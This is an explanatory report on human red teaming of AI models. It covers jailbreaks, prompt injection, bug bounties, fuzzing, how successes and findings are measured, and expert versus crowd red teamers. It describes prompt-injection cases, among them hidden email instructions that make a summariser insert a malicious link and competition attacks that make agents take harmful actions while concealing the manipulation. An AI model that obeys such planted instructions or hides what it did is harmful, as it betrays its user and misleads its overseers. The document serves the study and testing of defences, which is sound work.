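# What makes human red teamers effective, and how tools change what they find

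## Red teaming AI and finding vulnerabilities in software

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, meant to anticipate Soviet threats. Computer security specialists adopted it later, and then AI developers did. AI developers usually test a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers in ordinary language) or an application built around one.

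"Red teaming" has no settled definition. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They defined red teaming as a manual, non-malicious search for a model's limits, and in effect a team effort, since people built on prompts that others had published. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used the term to mean attacking one language model with another. Both usages are current, so any claim about what red teaming finds has to specify whether people or models did the attacking.

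### An hour of the work

A person red teaming a chatbot first chooses a goal, which is a particular output that the developer does not want. They write an input, judge how close the answer came to the goal, and revise the input until they get that output or give up and pick another goal. None of this requires programming, and Inie and colleagues regard that as new in the history of hacking.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that faces prejudice in South Korea, to get a commercial chatbot to produce stereotypes about such graduates. During the 45-minute sessions, each participant had the chatbot on screen beside a log for the transcript, a harm rating and the reasons for the rating. At first, conversations usually stalled and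 participants kept returning to a sheet of hints. After a first success, most improved quickly, then reused the structure of prompts that had worked and changed the characters.

The group made 82 attempts, each a single conversation. The average attempt lasted 6.7 turns and the longest lasted 26. Participants judged 52 attempts successful and 16 unsuccessful, and could not decide about the other 14. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that work, was therefore 63%. Fourteen of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short.

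Other organisers set more of the process in advance. In *STAR* (2024), 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a model. Each red teamer received a generated instruction naming the rule to try to get the model to break, chose a topic, talked for as long as seemed useful (about 16 turns on average), and then marked whether the model had broken the rule. Annotators judged the conversation afterwards, and arbitrators could consult the annotators' written reasons.

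For professionals, the loop is only part of the day. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China. One described reading about new threats, preparing test plans and a test environment, attacking, and then reporting to the departments concerned. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. Participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, some on fixed pay and some competing for prizes. An hour of red teaming is therefore a poor standard unit, and a discovery rate, whether per hour, per attempt or per dollar, is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions that produced it.

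### Jailbreaks, injections, bounties and fuzzing

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a company trains a tutoring model to refuse requests for finished homework, and a pupil words a request so that the model writes out the whole solution, that request is a harmless jailbreak.

*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, to divert it from its user's task. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a report by Microsoft's AI red team, describes an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant puts a malicious link in its summary. In a harmless version, the hidden line asks for a pancake recipe, and the summary ends with one.

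In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user acts against the wishes of the model's developer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider acts against the wishes of the user. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also recognises direct prompt injection, in which the user's own instructions override those of the application's designer, so the same attack can be called both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

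In *adversarial data collection*, people write inputs that a model gets wrong, for use in testing or training. A volunteer might write riddles about family relationships until the model names the wrong cousin. That riddle and its correct answer then go into a test set.

The remaining two terms come from software. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For example, a customer could collect a bounty for reporting that an online shop accepts orders for a negative number of umbrellas and refunds the difference. *Fuzzing* is feeding a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to make it crash. A tester might send a calendar program a million random strings in place of dates and keep the ones that freeze it.

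### Why software is the nearest source of evidence

Most studies of people attacking language models date from 2022 or later. Software security has a much longer record of what people and tools found, and sometimes of what it cost. The systematic record of fuzzing begins in 1990, when Miller and colleagues fed random characters to 88 UNIX utility programs, after noticing that line noise during remote logins caused crashes. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) recounts that between 25% and 33% of the programs crashed or hung. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, treats that result as the baseline for the three decades since. The baseline raises the question of how much a better-guided search can multiply the rate at which blind random input finds bugs, given the same resources. Anyone buying tools for human red teamers faces much the same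 question.

Microsoft paid over $20 million in bug bounties for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The money went to 562 researchers in 64 countries. The average was roughly $7,900 a report, and the largest single reward was $200,000. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, which announces a network of outside red teamers, Microsoft argues that independent researchers routinely find software risks that vendors alone would miss, and that AI needs the same outside scrutiny. Microsoft has reason to argue this because it is promoting its own programme, but the bounty figures give the argument some support, since Microsoft has its own security staff and still found thousands of outside reports worth paying for.

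*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts maintained collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which put many attack tools in one place, with AI red-teaming tools, which exist largely as research code. It also reports a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming, which found no case in the cybersecurity papers of a team exploiting an AI component. Hardly anyone, then, has directly checked whether the software results hold for AI. Applying them to AI is an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two kinds of search are.

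### Where the comparison holds

Neither AI red teamers nor people looking for software vulnerabilities can try every input. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the space of possible natural-language attacks as enormous. Nasr and colleagues add that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. A red teamer may therefore get a flat refusal, with no sign that changing one phrase would make the attack work.

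The failures that matter are often rare within that space, and Sinha and colleagues observe that it is often unclear how to look for them. How rare they are depends heavily on the target and the goal. The Korean participants, most of them without technical training, succeeded in more than half of their attempts. In the much larger competition that CAISI analysed, over 400 people made more than 250,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. Red teaming AI is most like finding vulnerabilities in software when the target already withstands the obvious attacks.

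Some people are more skilled than others in both fields. Nasr and colleagues argue that new attacks on computer systems come mainly from human ingenuity, supported by tools, except where the attack reduces to a simple search, as in fuzzing or password cracking. It is still unclear how far attacking a language model reduces to such a search, and the answer changes as automated attackers improve. Inie and colleagues summarise a user study with 92 participants, which found that people without special training could jailbreak models, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often.

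Two researchers can report the same software flaw in the same week, and red teamers of AI repeat themselves and each other just as easily. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early large-scale effort at Anthropic, describes crowdworkers who wrote a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and tried many different words in the blanks. They were maximising their hourly earnings, and each variant counted as a new attempt. Both fields therefore need a rule for when two successful attacks count as one finding, meaning a confirmed failure distinct from those already on record.

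### Where it weakens

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe ordinary security vulnerabilities as usually reproducible, explainable and straightforward to rate for severity. But when a prompt draws a harmful answer from a model, the red teamer may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or which similar prompts would also work. Some failures, such as gender bias in an image generator, appear only in the proportions across many outputs. To test for this bias, the Microsoft team wrote prompts that did not specify the sex of a secretary or a boss, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

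Recognising a failure can also take a person, sometimes one with particular experience or expertise. A fuzzing program can register a crash unaided, but it may struggle to tell a program that has hung from one that is waiting for more input. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), which applies fuzzing to software written by AI agents, names this as its main difficulty. Bias can be hard to recognise because a biased answer may look neutral or even kind. Kim and colleagues therefore recruited people who knew the prejudice from experience, and *STAR* matched annotators to the demographic group under attack. Even so, Kim's recruits could not classify 14 of their 82 attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported in January 2025 that models could judge simple matters such as the presence of hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine,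 where the team turned to experts.

The largest difference is in how a flaw can be fixed after it is reported. One of the Microsoft team's cases involved an AI video service that ran an outdated version of a common video-processing component. An attacker could upload a crafted file and reach internal systems. Updating the component and isolating it from the network closed that hole. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to replace. The developer can train the model further on that attack and others like it, which makes such attacks harder, but Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that defenders cannot rule attacks out. They cite a theoretical result that for any output a model has some chance of producing, however small, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it.

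Sinha and colleagues accept the difference but think people overstate it, because software also has flaws that can't be patched. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers respond by blocking known exploits, adding safeguards that make attacks harder, and layering their defences. Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming is a branch of software red teaming. Their opponents argue that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software, and want separate bounty programmes and reporting centres for AI.

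Much of that dispute is about how to organise teams. On that question, the reply that real attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it, is a good one, but it does not settle how far the numbers from software apply to AI. Software evidence about the search itself, such as how skill, tools and pay affect the rate of discovery, depends on features the two fields share. Evidence about how the supply of flaws shrinks as people find and fix them is less safe to apply to AI, because a patch removes a known flaw from a program, while retraining changes the whole model and may leave the old weakness partly in place.

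A weakness found in one model can also exist in others. In CAISI's analysis, some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

### Three purposes

Organisations red team AI to fix faults, judge whether a system is fit for release, or produce training data. One exercise can serve more than one of these purposes, but the best team for each is different.

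To fix faults, a developer needs to know about distinct failures, each explained well enough for someone to act on it. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams design the fixes, so the product teams have to be able to understand and use what the red team reports. For this purpose, a red teamer who finds five unrelated weaknesses and can describe the conditions for each is more useful than one who produces a hundred variants of a single trick. The work also lends itself to repetition. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles.

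A release decision depends on what a determined attacker could do, so a failure to break the system is only as reassuring as the red teamers were skilled. This calls for the strongest attackers available, with enough time to adapt to the defences and some independence from the developer. Ren and colleagues found that red teaming often takes place just before launch, when bad news is least welcome, and one contractor recalled furious managers ordering the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. When the decision is a choice among several models, the attackers must also test each one under the same conditions, or the results will reflect differences in effort as much as differences between the models.

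Training data needs volume, variety and reliable labels. A jailbreak that an expert spent two days perfecting is only one training example, and a developer may learn more from a thousand moderately good attacks by people who think differently from one another. Crowds can supply that many cheaply, but if the pay rewards repetition, they can also submit a thousand copies of the same insult template.

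## Deciding what counts as a finding and measuring the rate

A discovery rate is the number of findings divided by the effort spent. Before anyone attacks, the organisers have to decide what breaks the rules, who or what judges each attempt, when two successes count as the same finding, how to rate severity, and whether to measure effort in attempts, hours or money. Some of these decisions can change the rate by a large factor even if the attacks stay the same.

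### Writing down what counts as a violation

Scale AI, a company that red teams models for clients, starts with a taxonomy of what the team will test and a set of scoring rules. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that without the rules, two graders may disagree about whether the same exchange is a failure. The rules also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, which a team looking only for harmful answers would not record.

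The rule must also account for chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes a public event whose organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the developer's description of the model. Participants had to prove that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), an industry guide, also emphasises reproducible findings.

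A loose rule for what counts as a finding inflates the count. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 prompts that an earlier evaluation had used as harmful requests. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them had been counted as successes on the first request, with no attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, might break it for seven and would not for two. The earlier evaluation had reported success rates above 80% in that category and presented them as a breach of OpenAI's ban.

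Changing the rule after labelling can do as much damage. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) sorted 900 answers to jailbreak prompts into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Some answers explained how to protect card data when the prompt had asked how to steal it, and the rules did not specify whether that was a refusal or an evasion. Rulings on this and two other matters, all made after the first labelling, raised the share of non-refusals from 42% to 59% but left the share of compliant answers at 22%. Such rulings can therefore change a team's success rate much more if it counts every non-refusal as a success than if it counts only answers that deliver what the attacker wanted.

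### Choosing the judge

People often disagree about whether an attack worked. Two of Bin Safi's volunteers who sorted the same answers into six classes agreed on 85% of 40 answers from one model and 79% of 38 from another. In the validation exercise for *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed on 76% of 288 outputs, while an AI judge agreed with each of them on about 82%. A team that relies on people to judge attacks needs a second reader for at least a sample of attempts and a way to settle disputes.

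An AI judge can have a high agreement rate and still be useless, so agreeing with people more often than they agree with each other is not enough to show that it works. Bin Safi gave the same 900 answers and the same written rules to eight AI models. The resulting success rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, or from 12.2% to 24.8% without the three smallest models. On a second set of 900 answers, one of the small models recorded no successes but still agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the answers, because most were plain refusals and it could score well by recognising those. The small models mostly classified successful attacks as evasions, especially when the harmful answer was written as fiction or history. Reporting how many answers a judge put in each class exposes this fault without extra work.

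Better judges may also miss successes. On a smaller sample, Bin Safi's human labellers found compliance rates of 27% and 28% for the two sets, while the reference grader gave rates of 17% and 15% for the same answers.

False alarms, by contrast, inflate the measured success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four established AI judges with 6,642 human labels, on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, and found the judges only slightly better than chance. Averaging several judges did not help. An attack that tries thousands of variants and keeps whatever the judge flags accumulates false alarms. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that were actually harmful.

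The near-chance figure comes from an unusually hard sample, because the human labellers saw only outputs that another AI judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. The paper also gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which cannot be right. The correction removes false alarms but does not restore the successes that a judge missed.

Chouldechova and colleagues put both kinds of error into one formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then on average:

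measured success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two targets, and the judge classifies 80% of each target's outputs correctly. But it makes more false alarms on one target and misses more successes on the other. This difference alone produces measured success rates of 60% and 46%.

The formula also shows why judging gets harder as targets improve. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) checked its AI judge against human labels and found that the judge missed 23% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones. With those error rates, a target that really fails on 1% of attempts would appear to fail on about 5.7%, and nearly nine in ten of the flagged successes would be false. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none exploited a weakness in the scoring. When successes are rare, few attempts need this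 check, and it is well worth the time.

An AI judge also has to apply the team's own rules. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four AI judges records of AI agents at work and varied the written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction, so the policy did affect the verdicts. But rewording a policy without changing its meaning also flipped verdicts, up to 9.1 percentage points more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

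Models built specifically to judge safety can be harder to adapt to a new definition of "unsafe". *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges by telling them that only ball sports were unsafe. Most adapted, but two specialised safety models, Llama Guard and Nemotron, did much worse, probably because their built-in idea of "unsafe" was harder to change.

### Merging duplicates

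The best evidence on duplicates comes from fuzzing. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) took 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of a small program and ran each on 812 later versions to find which repair stopped the crash. Nine repairs stopped nearly all the crashes. A common automatic rule, which treats two crashes as different when the program took a different path through its code, counted more than 57,000 distinct crashes. Another rule, which compares the functions running at the moment of the crash, counted 595, but about 16% of its groups mixed inputs from different bugs, so a tester relying on it would have discarded real bugs as duplicates.

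Such errors can change the outcome of a comparison. One of the two fuzzers in that experiment produced far more "unique" crashes than the other, with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the two fuzzers were equally good.) When actual bugs were counted instead, the lead was small and the p-value was 0.066, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

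For software, two successes are the same finding if one repair stops both. AI red teamers can seldom apply that test, because retraining may weaken several attacks without completely removing any of them. They have to group successes by description instead, for instance by counting two as one finding when the same technique produced the same kind of harm. A rule that splits successes too finely favours someone who puts fifty different words into one template, while a rule that groups them too broadly hides rare failures. One of the nine bugs, for example, accounted for only two of the 57,142 inputs. The organisers should write the rule, with examples, before the exercise starts, have the same people apply it to every team's successes, and keep the raw attempts so that others can regroup them.

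### Grading severity

A simple count of findings gives a mild embarrassment the same weight as a dangerous failure. Oathout and colleagues grade each conversation on two scales. Graders first score the request from the prompt alone, because seeing a dangerous answer makes the same prompt look more malicious. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. The two scores together determine a grade from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). For example, a working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target.

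Anthropic uses a threshold instead. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked red teamers for a single attack that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An AI grader compared each answer with one from the same kind of model without safeguards, and the answer passed if it earned at least half that model's score. An attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

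The test of detail matters because an attack that gets past a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on an earlier system cut the underlying model's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. A team that counted every answer as a success would overrate such attacks. However, a demanding threshold can leave only a handful of findings to count.

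*UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, counts both rarity and severity toward a bug's quality. For AI, recording the two separately is safer, since a failure that nobody else found may still be trivial.

### Choosing the unit of effort

Attempts are easy to count, but the success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The South Korean participants in Kim and colleagues' study succeeded in 63% of their conversations. If the researchers had counted each of the roughly 550 messages as an attempt, the same 52 successes would have given a rate of about 9%. The choice of users also affects the rate. Cunningham and colleagues excluded users who had 5% or fewer of their queries refused by the safeguards, because some people might have been using the free access for other purposes. Including them would have lowered the discovery rate and made the defences look stronger.

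Hours are closer to what an organiser pays for, but remote workers' hours are hard to establish. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier Anthropic exercise, estimated a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate came from a survey of participants, who were paid the same whatever hours they reported. Any hourly rate from that exercise is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of two, even if everyone agrees on which findings to count.

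People and software can be compared by cost, provided the total includes wages or prizes, computing, and judging. A tool that produces a very large number of attempts can look cheap only because the cost of judging them comes out of someone else's budget.

### Five measures and two invented teams

In this invented example, two teams each work for 50 hours on the same target. Team A makes 1,000 attempts and has 100 successes, which reduce to 5 distinct findings. Team B makes 200 attempts and has 10 successes, which reduce to 8 distinct findings. The organisers have set 20 scenarios, each a specific failure for the teams to cause. They pay $60 an hour for the red teaming and $2 to judge each attempt.

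| Measure | Formula | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes per attempt | successful attempts ÷ all attempts | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | 10 ÷ 200 = 5% |
| Share of scenarios broken | scenarios with at least one success ÷ all scenarios | 9 ÷ 20 = 45% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |
| Time to first success | hours of work up to the first success | 0.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Findings per hour | distinct findings ÷ hours | 5 ÷ 50 = 0.10 | 8 ÷ 50 = 0.16 |
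| Cost per finding | total cost ÷ distinct findings | $5,000 ÷ 5 = $1,000 | $3,400 ÷ 8 = $425 |

Team A found a trick that worked within the first half-hour and used it wherever it could. Team B dropped each trick soon after it worked and looked for another. A developer who wants faults to fix should prefer B. Someone deciding whether to release the model may care more that A broke in so quickly and in so many scenarios. Severity could change the order again. If three of A's findings were critical and only one of B's was, A would lead by 0.06 critical findings per hour to 0.02.

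The share of scenarios broken depends heavily on the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance overall. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for its own method, which had 392 tries at each prompt, and 31% for a rival, which had one scored answer. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent prompts with no jailbreak, 50 times each, to a model that had been among the safest in the evaluation they were checking. At a setting that made the model's answers highly random, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in that evaluation had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

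Time to first success is most useful for well-defended targets. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two systems released six months apart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the expert time needed for an attack that worked across many harmful requests as 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours for the other. Both systems failed, so recording only whether they could be broken would have shown no progress. However, the measure depends on a single event, which luck can bring forward or delay. If a team works for 50 hours without succeeding, its result is "more than 50 hours", and leaving that team out of the average would make the target look weaker than it is.

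The measures can give different results for defences as well as for teams. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested had almost the same rate, about 0.009 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. But the red teamers reported that each vulnerability took an average of 33 hours to find in one system and longer in the other.

### Building a fair trial

Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing attack success rates to a clinical trial. Red teaming studies often give one side more tries, which is unfair in much the same way as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

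To test a tool, the organisers should assign it at random. If people choose, the most skilled may pick the tool, and the result will mix their ability with its effect. When there are few people, each can work both with and without the tool, on different targets and in a random order. When a trial compares two standing teams, random assignment cannot even out their skill, because skill is part of what the trial measures. Randomising the order of the scenarios still helps prevent one team from getting the easy ones while it is fresh.

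Both sides of the comparison need the same number of hours, including time spent learning the tool. The trial also has to run long enough, because the lead can change. In one experiment in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, one fuzzer was clearly ahead after 6 hours and the other after 24. Both sides also need the same version of the target, the same settings and the same scenarios. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences on whatever benchmarks the original papers had used, and warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences. Comparing Anthropic's four systems raises a similar problem, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and bounties partway through the series and began giving participants practice questions and scoring rubrics.

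Judges can be kept from knowing which red teamers had the tool, even though the red teamers themselves will know. Before judging, someone should remove names and traces of the tool from the transcripts and shuffle both groups' transcripts together. If an AI model does the judging, people should check a random sample from each group, because the judge's error rate may depend on the style of the attacks. The sample has to include attempts that the judge marked as failures, so that people can estimate how many successes it missed.

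*SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, repeats the field's main recommendations, which are to compare with a sensible baseline, count bugs rather than a stand-in for them, run many trials and test whether the difference could be luck. The usual advice is to run 30 trials of 24 hours each, but *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the studies it reviewed had run 30. For human red teaming, 30 trials would mean 30 people or teams on each side of the comparison, which few organisers can afford, so they should expect wide confidence intervals.

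The invented teams show how wide these intervals can be. If findings arrive independently, the 95% interval for A's 0.10 findings per hour runs from about 0.03 to 0.23, and for B's 0.16 from about 0.07 to 0.32. More than half the time, two equally good teams would split 13 findings at least as unevenly as 8 to 5. The p-value of about 0.03 for A's lead in successes per attempt overstates the evidence, because it treats 1,200 attempts as independent when A's 100 successes are five tricks repeated. This is the same mistake as counting crashes instead of bugs. In a trial with many people, the remedy is to calculate one result per person and compare those results, so that a prolific red teamer counts only once.

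Small counts also make real results uncertain. Anthropic's oldest system in the series had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand. The newest had one in 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. The 95% interval for the newest system's rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand, well above the oldest system's rate, so the newest system may be no harder to break than the oldest.

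## Choosing between experts and crowds

An organiser can hire a few specialists or open the target to hundreds of volunteers. The choice is hard because "expert" covers several abilities that often belong to different people. A biologist may know which answer would be dangerous but not how to get a model to give it.

### Four kinds of skill

Skill at attacking means being able to think of inputs that get past a safeguard and work out from a refusal what to change. Knowledge of the subject, such as biology, law or a language, lets a red teamer ask for something that matters and recognise a harmful answer. Familiarity with the target means knowing what the model or application can do, how its developers built it and how it has failed before. Persistence means being willing to carry on after many refusals.

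The South Korean graduates whom Kim and colleagues recruited did well with subject knowledge and little technical training, but the work tired them. On a standard workload questionnaire, they rated effort highest of six measures, ahead of mental demand, and one participant asked to stop ten minutes early. If 45 minutes of red teaming can be that tiring, people who will keep going for days are valuable for their persistence alone.

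Professional red teamers may have little experience. More than half of the practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed had been red teaming for less than a year, and none for more than four years. Organisers will learn more from asking candidates what they have broken, and how well defended it was, than from their years of experience.

### What experience adds

The clearest account of what experience contributes comes from a software study, *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018). Votipka, Stevens and colleagues interviewed ten testers, who look for faults in a program before its release, and fifteen hackers, who look for vulnerabilities afterwards, often for bug bounties.

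Both groups described much the same process. They gather information about a program, work out how it behaves, and find where outsiders can reach it. Then they try inputs there, watch for behaviour that might indicate a vulnerability, and report what they find. The middle steps repeat because searchers learn something about the program from each odd result.

The difference between the groups was how many kinds of vulnerability they had seen. Hackers work on many different programs, take part in hacking exercises and read other people's reports. Testers may know their own product far better, but they have usually seen fewer kinds of security bugs. So two people can follow the same steps and reach the same strange error message, but only one may recognise it.

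In these interviews, people explained their own results. Votipka and colleagues did not give both groups the same program and count what each found. The explanation probably carries over to AI because it concerns the person searching for flaws, not how the flaws are repaired. A red teamer who has seen a model fail in many unrelated ways has more things to try and is more likely to notice that a polite, partial answer is a failure.

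It also suggests that organisations can train skilled people as well as hire them, by showing newcomers a wide range of past failures. Training matters because qualified specialists are scarce in software, as Votipka points out in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (2020). Choosing where to search is also a skill. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* takes the process that Votipka and colleagues described and adds a step for choosing which software to attack.

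### How unequally people contribute

Bug bounty records hint at how uneven the returns are. The researchers Microsoft paid in the year to June 2026 averaged about 4.5 eligible reports each, but the largest single reward was roughly 25 times the average payment.

For AI, the early evidence comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, for which Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The workers made 38,961 attacks, and about 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Making many attacks doesn't necessarily show skill, particularly when most workers are paid for each set of conversations, so the researchers also estimated how effective each person was. They used an AI model's score for the most harmful answer the person got in each conversation. Some people were clearly better than average and others clearly worse. The interface assigned target models at random, so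 the better attackers are unlikely to have succeeded just because they got easier models.

Those results are out of date. The exercise predates ChatGPT, and the crowdworkers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, a rate that few crowds would reach against a well-defended model today. The 2025 competition that CAISI analysed gives a more recent picture, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

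The targets were AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Each of 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking a user's email for anything urgent. The red teamer controlled one piece of text that the agent would read during the job, such as a marketing message. A successful attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking a message about a critical deadline as read. In nearly every scenario, it also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the manipulation. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the answer. The organisers hid the names of the 13 models so that participants could not choose targets by reputation.

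Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote anything, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers would have to discover this information themselves, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message. Providing this information also narrowed the gap between experts and beginners, because it gave beginners some of the familiarity with the target that they would otherwise lack.

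The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting exact duplicates. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts). The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models had between 130 and 160 participants, and the weaker models did not systematically have more, so the differences in success rate probably reflect the models.

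The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts. The averages in this table are approximations calculated from the published totals and shares.

| | Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | Prompt injection competition, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 324 | 464 |
| Attempts | 38,961 | 271,588 |
| Share made by the 50 most active | 80% | 88% |
| Attempts per person among those 50 | 620 | 4,800 |
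| Attempts per person among the rest | 28 | 79 |

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Persistence explains at least as much as skill. The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successes. If the same people led in both attempts and successes, each of their attempts was about as likely to work as anyone else's, and they had more successes because they made sixty times as many attempts. They may still have been more skilled, for instance if they focused on the hardest models, but we can't tell from the totals.

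Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition and showed no sign of levelling off. For several models, successes rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective strategy and reused it. However, one trick can produce hundreds of successful attacks, so these counts don't measure how many different tricks were found.

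The attacks that worked most widely are better evidence of unusual ability. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest contained 63 attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A different person wrote each of the four largest groups, and nine people wrote the fifth. Searching for nearly identical attacks makes single authorship more likely, since people tend to reuse their own wording, but these attacks did work widely.

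Those four people made up less than 1% of the participants, so a team of 50 drawn at random from the 464 would have had about a 63% chance of missing all four. With a large open contest, the organiser doesn't have to guess who they are.

### Harder targets and a smaller pool

Gray Swan ran the competition, and its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks the kind of person who does well is changing (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Fortune). He says that when the company opened its public platform in September 2024, the targets were mostly chatbots. Red teamers could break the weakest within minutes, and clever ones could usually break the best-defended within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for it.

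Setting up a test of an agent takes far more technical expertise than arguing with a chatbot. The attacker may have to plant hidden text on a web page or forum where the agent will come across it. Fredrikson said that, as a result, fewer people were both able and willing to attack leading models. The community on the company's chat server had stayed at its peak of about 15,000, but he said it would have shrunk without a lot of work to keep people engaged. He also thought that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could still become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

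Gray Swan has a commercial interest in both claims. It sells red teaming to AI developers and recruits red teamers from its platform, so its network is worth more if skilled attackers are scarce. It also launched a training programme on the day the article appeared, which beginners have a reason to join if they can learn quickly.

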